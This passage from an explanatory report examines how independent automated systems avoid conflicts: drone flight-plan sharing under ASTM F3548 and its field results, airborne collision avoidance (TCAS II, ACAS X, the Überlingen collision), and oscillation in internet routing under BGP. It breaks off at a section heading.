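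Authorised bodies such as the police can also publish a restriction, which is a box of airspace that some or all drones must avoid for a time. For instance, a restriction around a planned helicopter flight lets suppliers plan around a crewed aircraft that has no plan in the system.

During a flight, the supplier checks the drone's reported position against the boxes in its plan, or the operator does so by an approved method. If the drone leaves its boxes, or its reports stop for too long, the flight becomes "nonconforming". The supplier then adds a new box covering where the drone might go and alerts the suppliers of nearby flights, who can also ask for the drone's position.

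Suppose wind pushes a drone 50 metres off its route, into a box that belongs to another company's flight. The other company can delay its drone, reroute it or rely on its sensors. If the first drone gets back into its boxes, its supplier deletes the extra box and the flight continues as planned. If it stays outside beyond a time limit, the flight becomes "contingent" and has to end, for example with an early landing. Suppliers or operators also monitor how often an operator's drones leave their boxes, because frequent exits may mean the boxes are too small.

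### When the directory or a supplier fails

Nobody can register a new plan if the directory is down, so several organisations run synchronised copies of it. Rios (2024), in the NASA memorandum *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes*, explains that this also avoided picking one company to run the directory for everyone. According to InterUSS's *Kubernetes deployment*, if three organisations run one copy each, the directory keeps working when any one copy fails. If two fail at once, it loses data.

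In the memorandum, Rios is wary of a different arrangement, in which separate directories update each other. He compares it to two prisoners in different cells who play chess on separate boards by calling out their moves. This can work, but mistakes are likely.

When a supplier fails, its competitors can still see in the directory that it has a flight nearby, but they can't fetch the boxes or the version number from it. They need a procedure for confirming that the supplier is down and planning without its answers. The FAA's *UFT Final Report*, on field tests of the standard, lists this procedure among the parts that needed more work, along with monitoring how well operators keep to their plans over time.

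ASTM wants a supplier's failure to stop flights rather than endanger them. If a supplier goes down, its customers' drones cannot start new flights. Drones already in the air can follow their registered plans, which suppliers checked before take-off. But if one of these drones drifts off course, its supplier cannot warn other suppliers, which would have to detect the drone themselves.

### Wing and Flytrex in the Dallas suburbs

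Seven delivery companies, including Wing, Flytrex, Zipline and Amazon's Prime Air, first tested the system on a simulated day of deliveries, according to CANSO's *Wing Simulating Sharing the Dallas Skies*. In July 2024 the FAA authorised Wing and Zipline to share airspace around Dallas. The operators agreed to exchange data and to stay below 400 feet in airspace that air traffic controllers do not manage.

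Flytrex and Wing began coordinated daily flights over the same communities in May 2025. In an announcement on Business Wire, the companies called this the first daily use of the system by two American delivery services in shared airspace. By January 2026, 17 suppliers and operators belonged to the national programme.

*Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) gives the companies' figures for January and February. The two companies made about 8,000 flights in overlapping airspace in Little Elm and Wylie, and flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days. In Wylie, a Wing site was only 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. Combined daily flights more than tripled from January to February. The system resolved every overlap between flight plans, and the companies reported no airspace conflicts.

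This is stronger evidence than most of the warehouse demonstrations because it comes from real drones flown by competing companies. But the system is built to reject conflicting plans, so zero conflicts among registered plans mainly shows that the software worked. The companies did not report how many plans they had to change, how long customers waited as a result, or how often drones left their boxes.

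The airspace was also fairly empty. Eight thousand flights over 31 days is about 260 a day, or 130 at each place. If those were spread over ten hours and each lasted ten minutes, there were 13 flights an hour at each place and only two or three drones in the air at once on average, though February was busier. Even if none of the 8,000 flights ended in a collision, the true rate could be as high as one in about 2,700 flights, by the usual statistical rule for events not yet observed. Showing that collisions are rarer than one in a million flights would take about three million flights without one.

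ASTM estimates that such planning makes mid-air collisions 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending mainly on how many drones take part and how often they leave their plans. If drones meet at random, a hundredfold reduction requires at least 99 per cent of them to take part, even if every participant follows its plan perfectly. With 95 per cent participation, 5 per cent of a participating drone's encounters are still with outsiders, so planning can reduce its collision risk at most 20-fold.

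### More drones and more refusals

An operator's chance of getting its preferred plan falls quickly as traffic grows. Suppose a new plan has a 1 per cent chance of overlapping with each plan already registered for that period. With n plans registered, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.99ⁿ. If drones are less punctual and need their boxes of airspace for about twice as long, the chance of each overlap roughly doubles.

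| Plans already registered | First choice refused, short boxes | First choice refused, long boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 50 | 39% | 64% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% |

A refusal often means only a short delay or a slightly different route. *A Simulation Framework for Fast Design Space Exploration* (2019) estimated how many flights a traffic manager would have to cancel. Without management, 9.22 per cent of simulated flights had a conflict when drones flew straight to their destinations, and 21.78 per cent did when they followed a street-like grid, presumably because the grid concentrates drones along the same lines. Management prevented the predicted conflicts but cancelled some launches, which reduced completed flights by about 4.4 per cent. Fewer flights were lost than had conflicts, partly because cancelling one flight can also clear the way for another.

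Heavy traffic can also overload the planning process. *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (Jessen, 2025) describes a simulation at MIT Lincoln Laboratory of a city with two suppliers and 40 planned flights. A new restriction, such as one for a VIP visit, forces all 40 to replan at once. Meanwhile, a drone already in the air has left its reserved airspace and has 60 seconds to get a new plan before it must declare an emergency procedure and perhaps land early.

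Whenever one supplier registered a plan, the other's unfinished checks became outdated and had to restart, up to five times per flight. When the 40 flights replanned within 30 seconds, the slowest checks took nearly 30 seconds. That left the airborne drone about half its available time to calculate a route, get the operator's approval and receive the new instructions.

This resembles livelock, since the suppliers keep making each other redo work. But a check restarts only when somebody else has succeeded, so the group makes progress, though an unlucky flight may not. Jessen suggests letting urgent flights go first. The simulated suppliers could only accept or reject a plan, not adjust it, so real suppliers might clear the rush faster. InterUSS has been working on the directory's speed and testing it under load, according to Unmanned Airspace's *InterUSS focus group turns its attention to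 DSS performance and scalability*.

Swerving in flight could cause another kind of congestion. A drone that swerves around a bird may leave its boxes and enter a competitor's, and the competitor's drone may then swerve into the path of a third. ASTM anticipates part of this problem. If a swerve takes a drone outside its plan and its supplier can't find a new plan without conflicts, the flight may have to become contingent, and other flights then have to deal with the box around it.

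Air traffic researchers measure such chains by simulating the same traffic with avoidance switched off and then on, and comparing the number of conflicts. As with the forced cryptocurrency sales, the chain would keep growing if each swerve caused more than one further conflict on average. *Simulation of Real-time Routing for UAS traffic Management* (2020) warns that avoidance in flight makes traffic unpredictable, and cites work in which drones that planned their own routes used the airspace very inefficiently. Measurements of chain reactions among delivery drones that share plans as well as avoiding each other in flight are hard to find, so nobody can yet say with much confidence how many drones a suburb could hold before swerves began to spread.

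### First come, first served

The order of registration is a simple tie-break rule that all suppliers can apply, but it favours businesses that can plan far ahead, an objection raised in *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (2021). A pharmacy may know in the morning which prescriptions it will deliver at six in the evening, while a restaurant can't register a burger delivery until somebody orders it. *Optimization-Guided Exploration of Advanced Air Mobility Congestion Management Strategies with Stochastic Demands* (2025) cites a study in which some fleets were delayed more than others depending on when they filed.

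The rule also rewards fast connections. In one of Jessen's tests, the directory always rejected a particular flight because the other supplier registered competing plans sooner. When Jessen slowed the other supplier's link, the directory began accepting the flight. Drone companies could spend money to reach the directory milliseconds sooner, as trading firms do with exchanges, without making deliveries any faster overall.

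An auction would take urgency into account. Suppose a pharmacy's drone and a restaurant's drone need the same box of airspace, and one has to wait two minutes. Waiting costs the pharmacy 10 cents a minute and the restaurant, whose food is getting cold, $1 a minute. Under a first-come, first-served rule, the restaurant would lose $2 if the pharmacy filed first. In an auction, the restaurant would outbid the pharmacy, and the delay would cost only 20 cents. However, a rich company could outbid a poor one whose delivery is more urgent.

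Another approach is to make the worst-off operator as well off as possible. In the example, the restaurant would go first at the start of the day. But if the two companies kept meeting, the pharmacy would have lost $2 after giving way ten times, and the restaurant would have to wait the next time. This protects small companies from always losing, but it requires knowing what each delay costs, and companies have a reason to exaggerate. *FairFly* (2020) bases fairness on the routes instead. If two drones have the same ten-minute deadline, giving one a one-minute route and the other a nine-minute route is unfair when a more even split exists.

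The 2021 version of F3548 sets no fairness requirements, though it makes suppliers keep records that could inform later ones. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* lists negotiation, priority and fairness among the topics for the next version. The choice of rule probably makes little difference with the few drones now flying over Little Elm and Wylie, so now is a good time to change it, before companies build their businesses around registering early.

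### Two Amazon drones and one crane

Sharing flight plans does not protect drones from obstacles that are not in any plan. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The crane's crew had put it up between 7:30 and 8 that morning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025) puts the first collision at about 9:49 and the second at about 9:58. The crane operator had stopped work and was examining the damage when the second drone struck. A battery caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

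The drones reached the crane nine minutes apart, so they were not in each other's way. Both of their plans could have been valid under F3548, and adding Wing's or Flytrex's plans would have made no difference. A published restriction around the crane might have prevented the crash, but somebody would have had to report the crane within the two hours it had been standing. Without one, the drones had to detect the crane themselves, and neither did so in time.

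The second collision should have been easier to prevent. Under F3548, a supplier treats a drone that stops reporting its position as nonconforming and adds a box around where it might be. The box doesn't mark the crane, and it disappears when the flight ends. But identical drones share blind spots, so the next one may miss the same obstacle. Amazon operated both aircraft, so it needed no agreement with a competitor to keep its other drones away from the place where one had just vanished.

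Amazon paused deliveries in Arizona the day after the crash and said it would resume them a day later, following an internal review (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*).

### Rules in the United States and Europe

American companies still need individual permission to fly drones beyond their operators' sight. The FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, in August 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Parts 108 and 146*, it would require connection to an approved data service provider. A companion rule, Part 146, would put those providers under FAA oversight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* adds that Part 108 would allow flights over people and within 50 feet of buildings and other structures. Drones would then fly closer to obstacles such as cranes.

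Mandatory connection would solve the participation problem among commercial drones but would still leave out small crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would have to give way to drones in some circumstances, but not near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. Pilots now generally have priority over drones, and they may have trouble giving way to a drone too small to see. More than half of the roughly 3,100 substantive comments on the proposal concerned right of way, according to DroneXL (2026).

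The FAA sent the final version of Part 108 to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). Congress set a deadline of 7 December for publishing the rule, but it was still under review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Ryan also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

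The European Union's rules for its system, U-space, have been in force since January 2023. Each member state decides which airspace to include. In those areas, drone operators must use a certified service provider, which authorises each flight. Special operations such as police and rescue flights have priority, and flights of equal priority are authorised first come, first served. Crewed aircraft that controllers are not directing must make themselves electronically visible to the providers, whereas the American proposal would make some pilots who are not broadcasting give way.

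European guidance names F3548 as a possible way to meet the U-space rules, so a supplier could use much the same software on both continents. FLARM, which makes collision-avoidance equipment, objects to dividing the work among many providers because each decides for itself which data to share and request. The version numbers partly address this problem, since a supplier must fetch its competitors' latest plans before it can register its own. However, the supplier could still compare those plans incorrectly, and its drones could still leave their boxes.

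## Collision avoidance between two aircraft

Route planning and air traffic controllers keep most aircraft apart, but both can fail, so airliners also carry equipment for the last minute before a possible collision. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) entered service in 1990. It works independently of controllers and advises pilots to climb or descend. Pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves, though on some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can do it.

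The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, lists four companies that sell TCAS II and reports that at least 25,000 aircraft carry it. The four products differ in detail, but all use the same rules for choosing a manoeuvre and coordinating it with the other aircraft. TCAS II thus prescribes the decision as well as the messages, whereas the warehouse standard VDA 5050 and the drone standard F3548 prescribe messages and leave much of the decision to each company.

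TCAS II also avoided the problem that has held back car radios, because it works even if the other aircraft does not have it. It detects other aircraft through their transponders, radios that reply to radar signals. Airliners already carried these, so the first airline to install TCAS II immediately gained protection from most other traffic. Systems from the 1960s and 1970s had worked only if both aircraft carried the same equipment, according to an FAA booklet on TCAS II.

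### An encounter second by second

Suppose two airliners are flying straight towards each other at 450 knots (833 km/h) each. A is at 36,000 feet and B is at 36,200 because of an error. A's TCAS unit sends a radio query to B's transponder about once a second. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and the reply contains B's altitude. The unit calculates from successive replies that the aircraft are closing at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second.

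The unit then estimates the time left until the closest approach, called tau:

tau in seconds = 3,600 × distance in nautical miles / closing speed in knots

At this altitude, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic" when tau falls below 48 seconds, which here is at 12 nautical miles (22 km). When tau falls below 35 seconds, at 8.75 nautical miles, the unit issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or level off. A resolution advisory also requires the aircraft to be within 700 feet of each other vertically, or about to reach the same altitude. A and B meet this condition because their altitudes differ by 200 feet.

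Tau alone would be a poor guide if the aircraft were closing slowly. If A were overtaking B at 20 knots, tau would not fall below 35 seconds until they were 360 metres apart. The unit therefore uses a modified formula that triggers the advisory by the time the aircraft are 1.1 nautical miles apart, however slowly they are closing.

To choose between climbing and descending, A's unit predicts the result of each. It assumes that the pilots take five seconds to react and then accelerate at a quarter of g to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. In 35 seconds that moves A by about 710 feet:

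climb: 710 − 200 = 510 feet above B

descend: 710 + 200 = 910 feet below B

The required separation at this altitude is 600 feet, so A's unit chooses to descend. It also sends B's unit a message that bars B from passing below A. B's unit has to check for such a message before it chooses. If it detects the threat a second after A's unit does, it can only choose to climb, and it sends back a message that bars A from passing above B. Both units repeat their messages at least once a second until the danger is over.

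EUROCONTROL points out that "coordination" is a misleading name for this, because the units don't negotiate but only transmit their intentions. The first transmission binds the other aircraft, so unlike intent-sharing between cars, this settles which one has to adapt.

Sometimes both units detect the threat in the same second and choose a direction before either receives the other's message. If the aircraft are at almost the same altitude, small measurement errors could make each unit place its own aircraft lower, and both would choose to descend. To break the tie, the unit with the higher transponder address, a 24-bit number that identifies the aircraft, reverses its choice, and the other must keep its own. If A's address is 5,000,000 and B's is 9,000,000, A continues to descend and B's advice changes to "climb" about a second later. Both units compare the same two addresses, whereas the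 distances that some of the simulated cars relied on could differ between cars.

In radar data covering about nine million flight hours over Europe, EUROCONTROL found 1,072 encounters with a resolution advisory, but both aircraft received one in only 170 of them. Often the first aircraft's response removes the danger before the second needs to act. If three or more aircraft meet, each unit coordinates with the others one at a time and may not find a manoeuvre that gives full separation from all of them.

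### The Überlingen collision

Opposite advice prevents a collision only if the crews follow it. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, on paths that crossed at a right angle. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators.

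| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic". |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
| 36 | The Tupolev crew begins to descend. At the same moment its TCAS unit advises "climb", and the Boeing's advises "descend". |
| 34 | The Boeing crew switches off the autopilot and starts to descend. |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev crew. |
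| 22 | The Boeing's unit advises a faster descent. |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports a "TCAS descent" to the controller. |
| 8 | The Tupolev's unit advises a faster climb. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died, 69 of them in the Tupolev. The Tupolev's crew had noticed the contradiction. The copilot remarked that TCAS was advising a climb, and the captain answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The controller then said that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

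The TCAS units had done their job, since their advice was opposite from the start. The controller's plan would probably have worked as well if the Boeing had stayed level. The danger came from combining half of one plan with half of the other:

| | Boeing stays level, as the controller expected | Boeing descends, as TCAS advised |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev descends, as the controller instructed | Tupolev passes about 1,100 feet below | Collision |
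| Tupolev climbs, as TCAS advised | Tupolev passes above | Tupolev passes far above |

This resembles the clash between northbound-first and southbound-first robots, except that the two conventions came from two authorities, TCAS and the controller, instead of two makers. The TCAS units had no record of the controller's instruction, and the controller did not know TCAS had issued any advice.

BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew manoeuvred against its TCAS advice. It also blamed the international and national regulations, the manufacturer's instructions and the airlines' procedures for TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. The industry had standardised the equipment but had not fully standardised what a crew should do when TCAS and a controller gave conflicting instructions. BFU also criticised the Swiss air traffic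 company for tolerating the practice of one controller working alone at night while the other rested.

A similar encounter over Japan 17 months earlier had nearly killed far more people. On 31 January 2001, the crew of a Boeing 747 obeyed a controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS advice to climb, while a DC-10 descended on its own TCAS advice. Both crews swerved at the last moment when they saw each other. The manoeuvre injured 100 people, but all 677 on board the two aircraft survived.

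### New rules and version 7.1

International rules now give TCAS priority over controllers. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre against it. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change the paths of the aircraft involved. Until then, the controller may unknowingly contradict the advisory, and at Überlingen the report came only 13 seconds before the collision. Some countries therefore also send advisories to controllers' screens automatically. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that pilots still don't always follow advisories.

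Engineers also changed the software. The Überlingen aircraft carried version 7.0 of TCAS II, which could reverse its advice during an encounter if the first advice was not working. But it failed to do so if the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically as they converged, which can happen when both descend together. Version 7.1 detects this situation, reverses the advice to the complying crew, and changes the other crew's advice to match what their aircraft is already doing.

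Version 7.1 allows such a reversal only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain. At Überlingen, a reversal could have come between 26 and four seconds before the collision, and might have made the Boeing climb while the Tupolev kept descending.

The new version also replaced the confusing instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". The old instruction always meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly, but some did the opposite, including in 15 cases over France in 2004 and 2005.

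These improvements took a long time to reach every cockpit. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), which helped to evaluate the new reversal logic, dates the proposal to 2004. The standard for version 7.1 followed in 2008, and Europe made it compulsory for all large civil aircraft only in December 2015, more than 13 years after Überlingen. In the first five years after the collision, EUROCONTROL counted eight more encounters in European airspace in which version 7.0 showed the same weakness. A disadvantage of putting identical logic in every aircraft is that they all share any flaw in it, and removing the flaw takes years. But airlines did not have to wait for one another to upgrade, since a version 7.1 unit can reverse its advice even if the other aircraft has an older version.

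### How ACAS X chooses its advice

The FAA has funded ACAS X, a successor to TCAS II, since 2009. Engineers wrote the rules for TCAS II by hand, including the 35-second threshold. For ACAS X, engineers assigned penalties to bad outcomes, including near-collisions, unnecessary alerts and reversals, and had a computer work out which advice keeps the expected penalty lowest.

The method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the closest approach. The computer first finds the cost of each possible situation at that moment, then uses the results to calculate the costs one second earlier, and so on:

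cost of an advice now = its immediate cost + expected cost one second later, assuming the best advice from then on

An invented example shows how this reduces unnecessary alerts. Suppose the penalty is 100,000 points for a collision and 50 for an alert. If the risk of collision is 0.1 per cent without an alert and 0.01 per cent with one, the expected penalty is 100 points without an alert and 10 + 50 = 60 with one, so the unit issues the alert. If the risks are 0.03 and 0.003 per cent, the expected penalties are 30 and 3 + 50 = 53, so the unit waits. A second later it has new measurements and can choose again.

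The computer does all this during development and stores the results in a table. In flight, the unit allows for sensor errors by considering many possible positions and speeds for the two aircraft. It looks up the penalty for each possible advisory in each case, weights the penalties by the probability of each case, and adds further penalties based on altitude and on coordination messages from the other aircraft. It then selects the option with the lowest total penalty, which is usually to issue no advisory.

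ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, exchanges coordination messages with TCAS II and uses the same address rule to break ties. The address is still necessary when two ACAS Xa aircraft meet, because the software contains no randomness. The compatibility of ACAS Xa and TCAS II suggests that agents can avoid each other without reasoning identically, as long as they share and obey the same messages and tie-break rule.

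The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS II would reduce near mid-air collisions by more than 90 per cent, even counting the few it would cause. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, from ICAO, the UN aviation agency, reports that ACAS Xa improved safety by a further 20 per cent or so in simulations and produced fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. These estimates depend on how pilots respond to the alerts, which was a factor in the Überlingen collision.

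ICAO accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS II version 7.1 in 2022, and the European Commission (2025) did the same for European airspace from March 2025. In April 2025, EUROCONTROL could not say when the first aircraft with ACAS Xa would fly there, because some components still needed approval and it was uncertain when manufacturers would supply the equipment.

### What the drone versions coordinate

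ACAS Xu, for larger drones, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. When it meets an airliner, it coordinates only climbs and descents, because the airliner's unit cannot handle turns. Some drone makers use their own avoidance systems, and EUROCONTROL warns that these systems' manoeuvres may not be compatible with those of TCAS II or ACAS X.

ACAS sXu is for small drones that fly beyond their pilots' sight, and it does not coordinate with airliners. These drones carry no transponder, so an airliner's unit cannot detect them and the drone has to do all the avoiding. The standard, published in December 2022, allows small drones to coordinate with each other over a direct radio link, but that link was not yet available in April 2025. Until the link is available, nothing in sXu prevents two delivery drones from choosing the same side. The drones normally respond automatically within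 a second, so no pilot would have to choose between two instructions, as the Tupolev's crew did.

### Turning right without a message

Pilots also have a rule that needs no radio. When two aircraft meet head-on, both turn right, which takes them to opposite sides because they face in opposite directions. TCAS II avoids collisions vertically because it cannot measure the direction of other aircraft accurately enough to advise turns. Up is the same direction for both aircraft, so having both do the same thing would not separate them, and TCAS II needs a message to coordinate their movements.

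Autonomous aircraft that avoid each other by turning can end up flying side by side as they keep trying to pass each other. *Avoiding Deadlocks Is Not Enough* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a case of this that the Netherlands Aerospace Centre had found in tests with two aircraft. The paper calls the problem blocking. Unlike a deadlock or a livelock, it eventually ends by itself.

Suppose A is flying north-east and B, which started north of A, is flying south-east, so their paths cross. Each has software that makes the smallest change of course that keeps it safe. For A that is a slight right turn, and for B a slight left turn. Both end up flying east, side by side, each blocking the other from crossing. This continues until one aircraft's destination lies directly behind the other aircraft, because only then is passing behind the other the smaller turn. If that point is 40 nautical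 miles further east and the aircraft fly at 480 knots, they stay side by side for five minutes.

In the researchers' model, a shared preference for turning right prevents deadlock, because it applies when both turns are equally good and stops the aircraft from switching sides together forever. It does not prevent blocking, which happens while one turn is still smaller than the other. If the second aircraft is at a random point on a circle around the first and its intended direction is random, the probability of blocking is one in eight, while the probability of deadlock is zero because deadlock requires perfect symmetry.

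One aircraft ends the blocking by briefly aiming at the other's current position, which makes its own safety software steer it behind the other aircraft. If both did this, they could block each other again, so they need a rule for choosing one. In Qi and colleagues' method, each aircraft estimates how long the flights would take if A gave way, if B gave way or if neither did, and picks the option with the shortest time. An aircraft that doesn't know the other's destination first turns away, watches the other resume its course, and works out the destination from the other's headings. If the estimates are tied, the aircraft use a fixed rule such as right-hand priority.

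In 100 simulated encounters likely to cause blocking, a fixed choice of which aircraft gives way shortened the average flight by 16.7 per cent compared with letting the blocking continue. Choosing by estimated time shortened it by 21.3 per cent. The aircraft kept a safe distance in every run, so a test that counted only collisions would have shown no difference between the three methods.

The method needs no messages, but both makers would have to use the same way of estimating time, or both aircraft might fail to give way. The model is also much simpler than real flight. It assumes two aircraft at the same speed and altitude, with perfect knowledge of each other's position and heading. Blocking matters less for airliners with TCAS II, which separate vertically and then return to the route their controller has cleared. Small drones have no controller to intervene when they block each other,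 and a delivery drone that spends five minutes flying beside a competitor's may have to turn back to save its battery.

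## Oscillation in internet routing and adaptive cruise control

Some groups of agents never settle, even when every member follows a sensible rule. Networks choosing internet routes can switch back and forth between them forever, and cars on adaptive cruise control can turn one car's light braking into a traffic jam. Each problem has a remedy that individual network operators or carmakers can apply on their own, without a coordinator. Network operators mostly apply theirs, but tests have repeatedly found that carmakers do not.

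### How networks choose routes

The internet consists of about 75,000 networks (Kastanakis, Giotsas and colleagues, *20 Years of Inferring Inter-domain Routing Policies*, 2023). Internet providers, companies and universities run them separately, and data often crosses several to reach its destination. The networks find routes with the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces to its neighbours the route it currently uses to a destination, as a list of the networks along the way. A neighbour that isn't already on the list may add itself and use the route too.

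BGP fixes the format of routing messages but leaves the choice of route to each operator. The operator gives every route a number called its local preference, and the routers automatically take the available route with the highest number, even if another route is shorter. Operators often keep these numbers secret because they reflect business agreements. The networks therefore share one protocol but follow thousands of separately written policies.

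### Three networks that cannot settle

*The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002) showed that networks' routing policies can conflict so badly that no set of routes satisfies them all. Its example, called BAD GADGET, has four networks and a destination, but three networks are enough to show the problem.

Networks A, B and C each have a direct link to a destination, D, and links to one another. A ranks the route through B above its own direct link, perhaps because B's link is faster. Likewise, B prefers the route through C, and C prefers the route through A. None of them accepts a longer route, so A can go through B only while B is using its direct link.

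| Change | A's route | B's route | C's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | through B | direct | direct |
| 1. C is direct, so B switches to C | through B | through C | direct |
| 2. A can no longer use B | direct | through C | direct |
| 3. A is direct, so C switches to A | direct | through C | through A |
| 4. B can no longer use C | direct | direct | through A |
| 5. B is direct, so A switches to B | through B | direct | through A |
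| 6. C can no longer use A | through B | direct | direct |

After six changes the networks are back where they started. Updating them in a different order would not stop the cycle, because no stable arrangement exists. If A goes direct, C goes through A, so B has to go direct, but then A switches to its preferred route through B. If A goes through B, C has to go direct, so B goes through C, and A loses its route through B. A stable arrangement would need direct and indirect routes to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three networks.

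With only two networks, there is a stable arrangement in which one goes direct and the other goes through it. They can still oscillate if both start direct and always update at the same moment, like the two robots that keep backing out of the corridor and driving in again. A small difference in timing is enough to end that oscillation, but no timing can end the one in the ring of three.

The switching can disrupt traffic. If A, B and C all switch to their neighbours at once, each sends D's data on to the next, and the data circles until a router discards it.

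A conflict can also stay hidden until something breaks. In another of Griffin and colleagues' examples, the fourth network has a direct link to the destination, and routing is stable. If that link fails, the fourth network starts relaying data between two of the others, and the result is BAD GADGET. Testing the system while every link was working would not have revealed the conflict.

Checking all the policies in advance is not practical either. Operators would have to reveal them, and even with full knowledge, deciding whether a stable arrangement exists is NP-complete. Griffin and colleagues identified the pattern to look for, a ring of networks that each prefer a route through the next one to a route of their own. They call this a dispute wheel. If the policies contain no dispute wheel, routing always settles on the same arrangement.

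BAD GADGET is a mathematical result, not an observed accident. In 2002, Griffin and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether conflicting policies had caused any of the instability that researchers had observed on the internet.

### The Gao-Rexford conditions

The business relationships between networks can help prevent oscillation. A customer network pays a provider to connect it to the rest of the internet. Two peers carry traffic between their customers for free. In *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, Gao and Rexford (2001) proved that routing always settles if the networks meet three conditions.

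Each network must rank routes through its customers above routes through its peers and providers. It may announce its customers' routes to everyone, but routes learned from a peer or provider only to its customers. No network may be a customer of its own customer, either directly or through other networks.

In the ring, suppose D is a customer of A, B and C. A may then prefer the route through B to its direct link only if B is also its customer. Likewise, B may prefer the route through C only if C is its customer, and C the route through A only if A is its customer. All three conditions together would make a circle of providers, so at least one of the three networks has to prefer its direct link. If C does, B goes through C, A goes direct, and the switching stops. C can end the loop alone, as one party could in the case of the two Amazon booksellers.

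The general proof lists the networks so that each comes after all its customers, which is possible because there is no circle of providers. The networks then choose in that order, and each one that receives routes from customers picks the best of them. It never needs to change its choice, because its customers have already made theirs and it ranks no other kind of route higher. A customer that reaches the destination only through a peer or another provider does not announce that route to its providers, so it cannot affect their choices later.

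The remaining networks have to use a peer or a provider. The second pass takes them in the opposite order, so that each network comes after its providers. By then its providers have chosen their routes, and its peers announce only customer routes, which the first pass fixed. Every choice therefore depends only on earlier ones. Numbering the halves of the hospital corridor prevented deadlock for a similar reason, since the chain of waiting could never return to its start.

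Real networks do not take turns, but Gao and Rexford show that they still settle in this order, whatever the timing of their messages. The guarantee also holds if any link or network fails, so a failure cannot produce BAD GADGET.

However, the conditions rule out some useful routes. *Enabling Novel Interconnection Agreements with Path-Aware Networking Architectures* (2021) mentions internet providers that prefer a route through a very large peer to a longer one through a customer. It explains that policies more complex than the usual ones would threaten stability unless several networks coordinated them.

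### How many networks comply

Operators have a financial reason to meet the first two conditions. A network earns money by sending traffic through a customer and usually pays to send it through a provider. It gains nothing by carrying traffic between two providers for free. Gao and Rexford suggested this might explain why the internet had not suffered from such oscillation.

Gill, Schapira and Goldberg surveyed network operators in late 2011 for *A Survey of Interdomain Routing Policies*. Of 76 who carried traffic for other networks, 87 per cent always preferred customer routes, and 68 per cent also followed the rule on announcements. One said they preferred customers "because they pay us". Those who made exceptions mentioned backup agreements and good paths to the servers of Google and the web content delivery company Akamai. The 68 per cent figure may be too low, because some respondents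 seem to have taken "peer" to mean any neighbour.

Kastanakis and colleagues read the local preferences of ten networks from public servers and found that 83 per cent of routes fitted the expected order, compared with more than 99 per cent in a similar study in 2003. The ten networks are a tiny sample and were not the ones in the earlier study. Kastanakis and colleagues also examined the published policies of 32 networks, including one of the ten. At least 83 per cent of each network's published preferences fitted the order, and for most networks all of them did. The researchers suspect that the published policies follow the order more closely than the settings on the routers do.

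The 83 per cent figure probably understates how often networks meet the conditions for stability. Kastanakis and colleagues counted a route as typical only if the network ranked customers above peers and peers above providers, while Gao and Rexford's proof requires only that customers rank above the other two. Swisscom, for example, gave peers and providers the same preference, so 44 per cent of its routes fitted the stricter order, but this equal ranking does not threaten stability under Gao and Rexford's conditions.

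Comcast gave customers and peers the same preference, which is a more serious departure. Gao and Rexford allow this only under an extra assumption, which fails if a chain of peers connects any network to its own provider. Such chains are probably common now, since links between peers grew from 19 per cent of all links in 2003 to 69 per cent in 2023.

In *Investigating Interdomain Routing Policies in the Wild*, Anwar, Niaz and colleagues traced the paths of data to 14 large content providers in 2015 and found that 64.7 per cent of routing decisions matched the standard model. Their test was stricter than the conditions because it required networks to choose one of the shortest routes. Only 8.3 per cent of decisions used neither the best kind of neighbour nor the shortest path.

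Exceptions are therefore common, but most are probably harmless. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for stability, and an exception causes oscillation only if it helps complete a dispute wheel. Nobody can rule out such wheels, because the policies are secret.

### Slowing the changes down

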